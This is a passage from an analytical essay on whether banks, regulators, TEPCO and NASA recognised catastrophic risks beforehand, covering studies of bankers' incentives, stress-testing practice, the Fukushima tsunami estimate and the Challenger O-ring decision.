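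Nobody in 1925 had ninety years of data from twenty countries, so it might have been impossible for even a careful investor to learn the pattern at the time. Baron and Xiong measured each boom using only information from before it, which prevents one kind of hindsight but doesn't establish that investors could have known what usually followed. Their results are strong evidence that shareholders underestimated the danger on average, but weaker evidence that they did so because of a mental shortcut.

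Baron and Xiong also argue that, since shareholders did not recognise the risks, managers were not taking them against the shareholders' will, and that giving shareholders more control would be unlikely to prevent every crisis. This seems right, but shareholders get much of their information about a bank from its managers. If managers saw the danger and played it down, shareholders would have been just as overoptimistic.

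### What bankers did with their own houses

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that people in the industry bought, to find out what they believed about house prices. In the twenty American metropolitan areas covered by a standard index, prices doubled on average between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent. A banker who expected the fall had a strong reason to protect his own money, whatever his employer was paying him to do.

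Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 people registered for a 2006 conference on securitization, the business of turning loans into securities. Most were mid-level managers who dealt in mortgage securities, and the researchers deliberately included many from firms prominent in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They used public records to trace the homes these people owned. For comparison, they used 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they also worked in finance and received large bonuses in the boom.

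If the securitization managers had seen a crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. They were especially likely to buy second homes and to move to more expensive houses. Their property dealings between 2000 and 2010 went significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. In the three years after the boom, they sold many of the homes they had bought during it, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last. This is the most direct evidence that people close to a disaster failed to see it, because the managers were risking their own money.

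The managers whose firms' shares did worst in the crisis also did particularly badly on their own homes. This might mean that the most optimistic people worked at the firms that took the most risk. It might also mean that people at failing firms lost their jobs and had to sell their homes when prices were low.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" and pointed to a mansion bought by the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that had bet against mortgage securities. A rich person may buy a large house to enjoy living in it, even while expecting its price to fall. Cheng and colleagues tried to allow for this by concentrating on second homes and moves to more expensive homes, whose timing is easier to choose than that of a first home. The comparison with analysts and lawyers also helps, since they presumably liked large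 houses too. But the researchers couldn't see all the managers' finances, and some managers may have protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares.

A more important limitation for failure scenarios is that the study tests only whether managers thought a crash was likely and close. Suppose a manager put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in house prices at 10 per cent, and otherwise expected prices to rise by 8 per cent. He would expect to gain about 4 per cent on a new house, so buying it would be reasonable. If such a fall would also destroy his employer, he would have good reason to report the danger, because a 10 per cent chance of failure is far more than any bank would openly accept. He could buy the house and still know enough to call the failure scenario plausible. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that bankers knew the crash was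 coming, but it gives much less evidence about whether they knew that the danger was too high.

It also can't show why the managers were unaware. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed pay may distort people's beliefs as well as their actions.

### Chief executives and their shares

Chief executives had much more control over their banks than the people at the conference, and many held large numbers of their banks' shares. If they had foreseen a collapse, they could have sold. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) found that the executives did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and found no evidence that they had hedged them. As a result, the executives suffered extremely large losses.

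Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined whether pay could explain which banks did badly in the crisis. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better, and some evidence suggests they did worse. Banks that paid more in options did no worse than others. A draft of the study reports the same for banks that paid more in cash bonuses as a share of compensation, and finds that other top executives' incentives were unrelated to performance. If chief executives had ruined their banks by chasing quick personal gains, we would expect at least some of these comparisons to come out differently.

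But this tests only the conflict between managers and shareholders. If shareholders themselves gain from gambles at creditors' expense, executives whose interests are closely aligned with theirs should sometimes run riskier banks. The finding that these executives' banks may have done worse, if anything, mildly supports that theory. It could also mean that the executives held more shares because they sincerely believed in their strategy.

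In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann challenged the argument from chief executives' losses by studying the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman executives about $1 billion. These sums were larger than the value of the shares they held at the start of the period, so both groups made large net gains even though their remaining shares lost almost all their value.

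A risky strategy can pay off for an executive overall even if it ends in a large loss. Suppose an executive at a risky bank takes out $300 million over eight years and then loses the rest of her shares. An executive at a prudent bank takes out $150 million over the same period and still has shares worth $100 million. Despite her loss, the first executive ends up $50 million richer than the second.

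However, these earnings don't show that the executives knew their strategy was dangerous, because they would have earned the same sums if they had merely been optimistic. *The Wages of Failure* reaches the fairly modest conclusion, quoted in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, that the influence of incentives "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously". The same article quotes the much stronger conclusion of Fahlenbrach and Stulz that chief executives' incentives "cannot be blamed for the credit crisis". The evidence on shareholdings doesn't seem to justify that stronger conclusion. It makes it unlikely that many chief executives expected their banks to collapse soon, but an executive who thought the risk of collapse was 2 per cent a year could also sensibly have kept her shares.

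Another problem with using share sales to infer what chief executives believed is that one who suddenly sold most of her shares would alarm investors and might start the collapse she feared. Cheng and colleagues add that loyalty to the firm can affect whether employees hold its shares, so they prefer to look at employees' housing transactions. These also avoid the risk of alarming investors, because a trader's sale of a holiday home would not deter anyone from lending to the bank.

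### Stronger risk officers and later bonuses

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had fewer bad loans in the crisis, which fits both explanations. A strong risk officer could have pointed out a danger that managers had overlooked, or stopped managers who had seen it and wanted to go ahead anyway. Their measure of risk management depended most on the risk officer's relative pay, which seems to reflect authority more than information, so the finding slightly favours the view that someone had to overrule the managers. But better-informed risk officers are probably also paid more.

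The evidence that deferring pay prevents losses is weaker. The chief executives in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study already had a great deal of money tied up in shares, which is roughly what deferral is supposed to achieve, but their banks did no better for it. Deferral could still help, because a chief executive who holds shares by choice can sell them if she becomes worried, whereas one whose bonus is deferred has to wait. Shares may also encourage gambles at creditors' expense more than a deferred cash bonus would.

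In October 2025 two British regulators, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses to four years, about half the previous length. They also allowed banks to start paying out the deferred money after one year instead of three.

A shock with a yearly chance of 2 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of happening within eight years, but only about an 8 per cent chance within four. Shortening the wait for pay from eight years to four therefore nearly halves the chance that a banker will still have money at stake when the shock arrives, and paying some of the money after a year also reduces the amount at stake. This should matter if bankers dismiss dangers that they expect to surface after they have been paid, but very little if they don't see the dangers at all.

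Britain's change could help to tell these explanations apart, but probably not soon. If the shock has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a given bank has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without it, whether or not its managers have become more careless. Researchers would learn more quickly from changes in banks' exposures and written estimates of danger after the new rules.

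## What supervisors found when banks tested themselves against disaster

Bank supervisors read risk estimates that banks never publish, and they can question the people who wrote them. In his 2009 speech, Haldane recalled that a few years before the financial crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, started holding seminars with financial firms about stress testing. At the first meeting, the officials asked which stresses the firms routinely tested, and the firms described very modest ones. Haldane recalled wondering whether the cause was disaster myopia or the difficulty of working out how trouble would spread from one firm to another.

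One of the bankers gave a simpler explanation, that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, the staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers stared at their shoes. Haldane thinks the crisis proved the banker right, since the man lost his bonus and the government stepped in.

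His prediction came true, but that doesn't show he was right about why the tests were mild, since bankers who had never thought about a rescue could have run the same ones. Also, someone who would lose her job in a crash normally has a reason to prepare for one. His reasoning works only if she can do little to prevent the loss, or if she earns more in the quiet years than the crash would cost her.

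The evidence is a single remark by an unnamed person, which an official recalled years later in a speech calling for reform. But that person had little reason to invent it, because it embarrassed his own industry in front of its regulators. The others may have kept silent because they agreed, or only because they were uncomfortable.

Haldane also reported that when officials asked banks to estimate the effects of a recession like the one then under way, some replied that they ran such tests only once a year to satisfy the rules, and that a new one would take months. If a bank needs months to answer such an obvious question, its managers can't have been relying on the answer. They may have neglected the tests because they saw no danger, or because they preferred not to look.

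### Severe tests that cost very little

The Basel Committee gathered evidence from many more people for its 2009 review. It held discussions and workshops with the industry, sent questionnaires, read the industry's reports and drew on what national supervisors had learned in their ordinary work. It did not publish a count of banks or answers, so readers can't check how many banks it means by "most" or "often".

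Supervisors found that before the crisis, scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses of no more than three months' earnings, and usually much less. For the bank on the holiday coast, which earns £10 million a year, three months' earnings is £2.5 million, or about 3 per cent of its net worth. The bank could lose that much every year and still make a profit. The collapse of the tour operator could wipe out the bank's entire net worth of £80 million, a loss thirty-two times as large.

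Most senior managers saw little value in reverse stress tests at the time, because they thought the disasters had only a remote chance of happening. This reasoning is circular, because it uses a low estimate to justify skipping an exercise that might have led them to question that estimate.

The Basel Committee also found that banks shared information poorly internally. In some cases, the staff who lent to households were already cutting back on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. These banks had the evidence they needed, and not everyone in them had forgotten the danger. The traders may not have heard about it, or they may have had financial reasons to ignore it.

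The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) covers fewer firms in more detail. Supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, then met their senior managers in November 2007. They compared firms that had lost heavily with firms that had not, and found that the better performers shared information more effectively across the firm and made more use of scenarios in their stress tests.

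The heaviest losses came from mortgage-backed investments that some firms had kept because they thought them especially safe. These firms had not recognised that mortgage losses could grow large enough to affect these investments, and several discovered that their total exposure was bigger than they had realised. Guttentag and Herring count this kind of ignorance as a symptom of disaster myopia, and it explains these losses better than a knowing gamble does. But the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, which could have made the successful firms' habits look wiser than they were. The supervisors also finished their analysis before the turmoil ended.

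Klaas Knot, who chaired the group behind the Basel review, said in Risk.net's *Stress tests were ignored in lead-up to crisis, Basel risk head says* that staff who designed stress tests had told his group they could design whatever they wanted, but that their boards and senior managers weren't interested. When they proposed severe tests, they were "almost laughed away".

Knot had met the same resistance when he was a supervisor at the Dutch central bank. Dutch banks sponsored conduits, separate entities that bought assets with short-term borrowing. In spring 2007, he and his colleagues asked the banks what would happen if the lenders withdrew and the banks had to take the assets back to protect their reputations. The banks refused to do the calculation because they considered it irrelevant, and insisted that there would always be a market at some price. Knot remembers the market drying up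 a year later, but the Senior Supervisors Group dates the trouble to the summer of 2007, a few months after the banks refused.

The banks had what Knot called a "huge fight" with their supervisor over whether to do the calculation. This is harder to explain than a decision to do it and then call the scenario unlikely, which could have been reasonable. The banks may have treated the probability as zero and thought the calculation a waste of time, and if new tests took months, it was a lot of work. But they may also have expected that a large figure, once written down, would lead to a demand for more capital.

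The banker at Haldane's meeting said staff had no reason to write severe tests, while the staff who spoke to Knot's group said they were willing to write them but their superiors rejected the idea. Both accounts could be true, either of different banks or of the same bank a few years apart, since staff whose proposals get laughed at will probably stop making them. In either case, a board that received only mild tests could sincerely believe the bank was safe.

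### A disaster that every bank had to design

In December 2025, the ECB (2025), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, announced an exercise that would make this kind of refusal much harder. It told 110 banks to each design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce their core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This ratio is a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, divided by its assets, weighted for risk.

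Suppose the bank on the coast has £500 million of assets after this weighting, so its £80 million of net worth gives it a ratio of 16 per cent. The ratio would fall to 13 per cent if the bank lost £15 million. That loss is smaller than the £20 million it lost in the ordinary recession test, which it passed.

The ECB based the 300-point target on years in the past fifteen to twenty when a national banking sector in the EU had lost capital. The median fall was 225 to 250 points. The target is therefore somewhat worse than a typical bad year for a whole banking sector, but it would leave a healthy bank far from failure. It was a minimum, and about 20 per cent of the banks chose a harsher one. A bank that cared only about looking safe would have had no reason to do that. But the exercise replaced a reverse test that banks already had to produce each year, so some of them may have adapted a harsher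 scenario they had on file.

The ECB let banks assume changes in central bank interest rates, but no government support beyond what governments had already approved. On paper, a bank could therefore no longer answer, as Haldane's banker had, that the state would step in. Its managers might still have privately expected a rescue.

The banks generally did the exercise competently, and most translated a war, a trade dispute or a cyberattack into loan losses and lower income in a way that made economic sense to the ECB. The weaknesses in their exercises mostly made the disaster look easier to survive. Some banks assumed they could keep expanding their business in a severe downturn. Several expected hardly any strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with what it might have to pay out in a month of stress,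 and the legal minimum is 100 per cent. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell only from 186 to 163 per cent. A three-point loss of capital might not frighten depositors by itself, but the ECB warns that losses and funding problems have tended to come together in past crises.

The banks also planned many of the same rescue actions. Fifty-nine per cent would suspend or cut payments to shareholders, half would reduce or stop new business, 40 per cent would sell loans or other assets and 22 per cent would raise new capital. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but asset sales may raise less than expected if many banks sell at once. A bank that expects to sell £20 million of loans at a 5 per cent discount plans for a loss of £1 million. If the other forty-three banks with the same plan push the discount to 20 per cent, it loses £4 million, and banks that hold similar loans may have to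 value them lower too. The five lenders to the hotel chain made a similar mistake when each expected to get its money out before the others.

Banks could find it easier to cut dividends when they all do it, because investors are less likely to take a cut as a sign that one bank is in trouble. But past experience gives some reason to doubt that they would do it unprompted. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official, points out in *Are stress tests still worth the stress?* (Systemic Risk Centre, 2026) that the Bank of England and other central banks thought it necessary to restrict dividends themselves during the pandemic.

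About a quarter of the banks explicitly named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Israel and Iran had already fought a twelve-day war in June 2025, six months before the ECB set the task. The ECB doesn't say when each bank wrote its scenario. *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, by the financial technology company FIS, puts the deadline at the middle of 2026 and gives its foreword the heading "When the scenario becomes the reality". Some banks may therefore have been describing events that had already begun, so we can't infer much from the figure about their ability to see a new danger coming.

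The availability heuristic predicts that banks will name dangers that have recently been in the news. The same banks often named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, which had been going on for years. It is reasonable to name a current danger, because an ongoing war is more likely to escalate than a new one is to break out. If the ECB repeated the exercise, it could compare the lists to see whether banks dropped dangers that were no longer in the news, even though their loans were just as exposed to them.

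### Choosing a convenient disaster

The ECB's 2026 exercise fixed the outcome, so a bank could not complete it by saying that nothing could reduce its capital by three points. In 2007, a Dutch bank had been able to answer that there would always be a market for its conduits.

The banks still chose how the loss would happen. The managers on the coast could reach their £15 million loss through the collapse of the tour operator, or through a war that closed every airport in Europe for a year. Directors would be much more comfortable with the war, because the tour operator's collapse suggests that the bank should lend less to hotels. They could agree that a war would be terrible but call it implausible, and the PRA's rule would then not require them to do anything about it.

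Some of what the ECB found fits this behaviour. Banks differed widely in how severe a shock they needed to reach the target, and in some cases the ECB saw no clear connection between a bank's scenario and the loans most vulnerable to geopolitical trouble. The ECB suggests that a bank that needs an implausibly severe shock may either be very safe or have models that respond too little to bad news. Such a bank might also prefer a disaster that nobody would expect it to prepare for. There is no direct evidence that any bank chose its scenario for this reason, and crude modelling would produce the same pattern.

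Supervisors could make this harder by asking for the most likely route to the loss, or for the mildest shock that would produce it. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario it considered most relevant and material, and noted that this need not be the most likely one. The published results include no probability estimates. The exercise is good evidence that banks can imagine a serious loss when a supervisor insists, but almost no evidence about whether their boards would have dismissed it.

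The consequences for the banks were also limited. The ECB (2026) said the results would not change its guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, although poor work could count against a bank in its regular supervisory review. If the banks expected this, they had less reason to hide a weakness than in a test that set their capital, but also less reason to look hard for one.

### Letting supervisors choose the scenario

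In 2009, Haldane proposed a five-point plan under which the authorities, rather than the banks, would design the scenarios, in part because he thought they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia. Banks would regularly test themselves against the same scenarios, so that officials could compare the results. Officials would then work out how the banks' responses would affect one another, for example if they all sold assets at once, and run the test again with those effects included. The results would go to each bank's risk committee, and its executives would have to explain how they would respond. Regulators would use the results in deciding how much capital and cash each bank should hold, and he saw a case for publishing them.

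The plan would help even if officials could foresee disasters no better than bankers can. An analyst who proposes a disaster scenario may annoy her manager, but nobody can blame her for running one sent by the central bank. This addresses the problem that Haldane's banker and Knot's informants described.

It helps less if nobody at the central bank thinks of the disaster either. Earlier in the same speech, Haldane says that officials are just as prone as bankers to the biases that long stability produces, and admits that the tests officials required relied too heavily on the calm decade before the crisis. He doesn't really reconcile this with his hope that officials would be more immune than bankers.

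Guttentag and Herring had doubted, for several reasons, that supervisors would do much better than banks. Supervision had developed to assess a bank's current condition, so supervisors found it hard to object when a healthy bank was exposed to a ruinous shock of unknown probability. They did not think they had the competence or the legal authority to limit a bank's exposure, and in optimistic periods they were likely to share the banks' myopia.

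A severe interest-rate shock between 1978 and 1981 brought the American savings and loan industry close to insolvency, but its federal supervisor did not begin developing a way to confront lenders with their exposure to interest rates until 1984. Regulators likewise began to require extra capital against loans to foreign countries only after the debt crisis, and mostly for countries already in difficulty. Guttentag and Herring point out that such constraints are least needed at that stage, because the banks have just been frightened into caution.

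Late action doesn't prove that the supervisors were myopic, any more than a bank's losses prove that its managers were. A supervisor who saw the danger in 1978 would still have had to persuade lenders, and perhaps Congress, to give up profits because of a shock whose probability nobody knew, which was much harder than persuading them after the shock.

American supervisors eventually took an approach to foreign lending that Guttentag and Herring call "measure and confront". They defined exposure in the same way for every bank. Then, without telling banks to lend less, they made sure that each one knew how its exposure compared with the total for other banks, that it had a proper system for deciding on exposure, and that its directors heard about any exposure above a set level.

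Informing the board about an exposure should work well where the directors have not been paying attention or have not been told. On the coast, a supervisor might show the board that half the bank's hotel loans depend on one tour operator. Guttentag and Herring think this may also restrain managers with short horizons, presumably because directors who know about an exposure can ask about it. But the decision stays with people who may gain from the exposure, and Guttentag and Herring doubt that informing the board is enough to overcome the pressures involved. The ECB's exercise has the same limitation, since a bank has to confront a loss in writing but can then leave its lending unchanged.

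Guttentag and Herring still thought that supervisors could resist myopia better than banks, provided they organised their work around doing so. They wanted formal procedures for identifying shocks with more than a trivial chance of happening, and limits on banks' exposure to those shocks, similar to the existing limits on lending to a single borrower. Such limits would stay in force even when nobody was worried, though somebody would still have to decide which shocks needed them.

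A supervisor who tests only one scenario can easily choose the wrong shock. Til Schuermann, also writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), gives the example of the American test for 2023. The Federal Reserve used its standard severe recession, in which interest rates fall, even though inflation was a danger and central banks were raising rates steeply. Silicon Valley Bank, a large Californian lender, failed that March after higher rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The supervisors had noticed one new danger, because the test included a sharp fall in commercial property values after the pandemic had emptied many city offices.

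Schuermann recommends using at least three scenarios and having banks and supervisors run their own tests at the same time. Banks know their own business better but tend to be more optimistic about surviving a shock, while supervisors can compare all the banks. A supervisor might notice, for example, that five banks on the coast depend on the same tour operator and that four have left it out of their scenarios. The Basel Committee similarly advised supervisors to set common scenarios, but warned that these could not replace the banks' own because they don't fit each bank's particular weaknesses.

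### When everybody passes

Aikman argues that official stress tests have become predictably reassuring. His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test, in which world economic growth fell about seven standard deviations below its average, far outside almost all past experience. The British banks' core capital ratio fell by five to six percentage points, and no major bank fell below its required minimum. At about the same time, an estimate based on share prices suggested that the banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital after a large fall in world markets.

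He blames this partly on the models. The Bank of England's scenario was extreme, but the models assumed that much of the financial system would keep working. Banks could still borrow, though at a higher price, and no large foreign bank collapsed in disorder. The banks also knew when the worst would be over. A bank that knows a recession will end in two years can plan to use up its spare capital by then, but in a real recession it would probably hoard it.

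Aikman also thinks supervisors have their own reasons to prefer good news. If a test shows that banks are weak, people will ask why the supervisor let them become so. In 2016, the Bank of England found some shortage of capital at three banks. In 2017, it reported that for the first time no bank needed to strengthen its position, and its later results were similarly reassuring. It described the 2021 test as a "cross-check" on its existing judgement that the banking system was resilient. Aikman complains that officials put too little effort into asking whether the results are believable, though he does not accuse anyone of fixing them.

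The banks may have passed because they are much safer than they used to be. According to Schuermann, American banks had about $4.80 of common equity for every $100 of assets in 2006 and about $8.90 in 2024. Share prices are also an imperfect guide to a bank's safety, since investors may mark down a bank because they expect low profits, without thinking it likely to fail.

A test that nearly every bank passes provides little evidence that the banking system is sound. Suppose a sound system passes 99 per cent of the time and a fragile one passes 90 per cent of the time. If the two seemed equally likely before the test, a pass should raise the estimated chance that the system is sound to only 52 per cent. If a fragile system passed just 30 per cent of the time, a pass should raise it to about 77 per cent. Making the recession in the test deeper helps only if it also makes fragile banks more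 likely to fail.

Aikman warns that reassurance could even increase the danger. If the authorities keep announcing that banks can survive almost anything, banks and investors may sensibly take more risk and spend less on watching for rare disasters. Guttentag and Herring made a similar argument about hopes of a rescue, but here the supervisor would be directly lowering estimates of the risk.

Aikman observes that stress test results often look worse when someone other than the supervisor runs the test. In October 2020, the International Monetary Fund estimated that core capital ratios would fall below 8 per cent at about 30 per cent of the world's most important banks in its scenario. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Fund tested different banks against a different scenario.

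He would like the authorities to make more use of reverse tests and ask what it would take to break the banking system. A supervisor that ran such a test honestly would face much the same problem as the analyst in Haldane's story, because a plausible answer would embarrass the organisation that had to publish it. The ECB said at the outset that it would publish only aggregate results. Banks may be more candid if their individual results stay private, but outsiders can't examine the scenario each bank chose.

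## Case reports of firms that had seen the danger and set it aside

After a disaster, an official inquiry can demand papers that outsiders would otherwise never read, and can question the people who wrote them. Sometimes these papers include a fairly accurate description of the failure, written by the organization's own staff before it happened. Such a warning shows that someone there saw the danger, but not necessarily that managers knowingly dismissed it. The person who set the warning aside was usually not the person who wrote it, and may not have believed it.

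### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). The water cut off almost all power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Nearly three years earlier, a TEPCO subsidiary had calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant, whose reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, TRT World reported in *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*. It drew on a 2002 assessment by the government's earthquake research headquarters, whose experts thought a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off that coast, even off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. They estimated the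 chance of one starting along any given stretch of the trench at about 6 per cent in thirty years, or roughly one in five hundred a year.

Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, heard the result in June 2008. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), he decided in July to refer the matter to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the industry used to estimate tsunamis. A barrier in the sea would reportedly have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. TEPCO built nothing while it waited for the society's review, which was still under way when the earthquake struck. TEPCO told its regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

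TEPCO later described the calculation as a trial based on hypothetical assumptions. The society's method did not cover tsunamis from the trench off Fukushima, and there was no agreed model of how one would start there. Using that method, TEPCO expected water of only 5.4 to 6.1 metres, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), and it had raised pumps and made buildings watertight accordingly. TEPCO's doubts had some basis, since the research headquarters graded its own confidence in this part of its assessment as C, on a scale from A to D.

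However, the barrier would have been a good investment even with the science in doubt. A court later put the damage to TEPCO at about ¥13.3 trillion, so a barrier costing ¥50 billion would have been worth building if it had a better than 0.4 per cent chance of preventing the accident. Directors who gave the 2002 assessment only a one in ten chance of being right would still have faced a 0.6 per cent chance of such an earthquake in thirty years. This calculation ignores interest and assumes that the barrier would have worked.

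Japan's official inquiries explained TEPCO's inaction in different ways. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded in *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* that TEPCO thought a larger tsunami was too unlikely to prepare for. An official told the committee that if they had started to assume natural disasters of this kind, "there'd be no end to it". This reasoning is close to the threshold heuristic. He may well have been sincere, but he testified after the accident, when officials had a strong reason to say that they had never imagined such a thing.

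NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission, put more weight on the company's interests. It found that when somebody raised the danger of a tsunami, TEPCO considered only whether it might have to suspend its reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits. It also found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

These explanations are compatible, because a manager who fears that a warning will shut his reactors has a motive to find its science weak, and here the science was uncertain. Regulators had a similar motive, because they had told courts that existing rules made the plants safe enough. The government's committee thought the regulators had worried that stricter rules would amount to admitting the old ones were inadequate.

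### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives. A panel of citizens then forced a trial over the deaths of more than forty hospital patients after their evacuation. Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata argued that the data were unreliable and that they had trusted the officials in charge of nuclear safety to take suitable measures. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. Katsumata died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan made the other two acquittals final. It agreed with the lower courts that the accident had been unpredictable, as The Japan Times (2025) reported.

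Other judges reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2022, in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and that nuclear operators had to prevent even unlikely accidents. It ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award. According to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), the court did not regard the experts' predictions as "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal.

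The courts largely agreed on what the executives had been told but disagreed about how seriously a reasonable executive had to take it, which is again a judgement of plausibility. The 2019 court thought that only shutting the plant down would have been sure to prevent the accident, and it wanted a much firmer warning before it would demand a shutdown. The law professor Masahide Maeda (2025) considers the final acquittals unsurprising under Japan's settled law of negligence, in which judges also weigh the value of the activity that caused the harm. The acquittals are good evidence that the executives' doubts were defensible, but they don't establish that running the plant for three more years without extra protection was a sensible risk.

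A sea wall might not have saved the plant. The real earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released about eleven times as much energy as the one in TEPCO's calculation. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* quotes a high court judge as finding that a stronger wall based on the estimate would not have kept the water out. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view of the government's liability in 2022, by three votes to one. But TEPCO could also have sealed key rooms or moved some of its backup generators and switchboards uphill, which would probably have been quicker than building a wall.

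The executives who postponed protection do not currently have to pay for the accident, but TEPCO still has to compensate the victims because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable whether or not it was negligent. The Osaka District Court ordered the company to pay another ¥90 million last month, as Jiji Press reported in *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

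The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed it had stiffened in the cold. Since 1982 NASA had listed a failure of this joint among those that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in a memo that they could lose a flight unless they made the problem their first priority.

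The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

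Plenty of evidence contradicted the managers' figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought NASA might get the rate a little below 1 in 100 by taking special care, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Officials treated the need for safety as evidence that they had achieved it. They replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was necessarily close to 100 per cent.

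The shuttle's first twenty-four flights returned safely, which was consistent with both estimates of the risk. That would happen 79 per cent of the time if the engineers were right and almost always if the managers were. The twenty-fifth flight was lost. The chance of at least one loss in twenty-five flights is 22 per cent at the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent at the managers', about nine hundred times smaller. A single failure is usually weak evidence about an estimate of a rare disaster, but the managers' estimate was so low that one accident nearly refuted it. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

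Feynman gave two possible reasons for the managers' figure, without deciding between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, or they may have "sincerely believed it to be true", which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a third explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what they originally expected.

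After the shuttle's second flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the O-rings, which the design was supposed to prevent. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could survive considerably more damage, and classified the erosion as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each decision went through NASA's formal safety reviews and made the next one easier to justify.

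On one flight an O-ring eroded a third of the way to the point of failure, and NASA claimed from this that the ring had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the rings to erode, so the damage showed that something was wrong. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

The joints had shown damage on seven earlier flights, and the safe return of all seven was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. If each of those flights had had a one in ten chance of disaster, all seven would still have returned safely 48 per cent of the time.

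This process differs from the one Guttentag and Herring describe, in which people forget a danger because nothing reminds them of it. NASA's engineers had frequent reminders, and if they had judged the danger by how easily they could picture it, each damaged ring should have worried them more. In Vaughan's account, the damage made them less worried because it kept turning out to be harmless.

The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA's booster managers objected that the link between cold and leaks was unproven, since gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day, and that each joint had a second ring in reserve. They also disliked a new temperature rule that could delay many winter launches. Thiokol's managers then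 conferred privately and withdrew their engineers' recommendation.

The commission concluded that they did this to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan thought the commission had overstated such motives. She found no evidence that NASA's managers had broken their own rules or knowingly risked the crew's lives to meet a schedule, and she noted that the engineers could not support their fears with the kind of data NASA normally required. Her explanation works well for the years in which almost everyone accepted the erosion, but less well for the last six months, when managers overruled some engineers who no longer accepted it.

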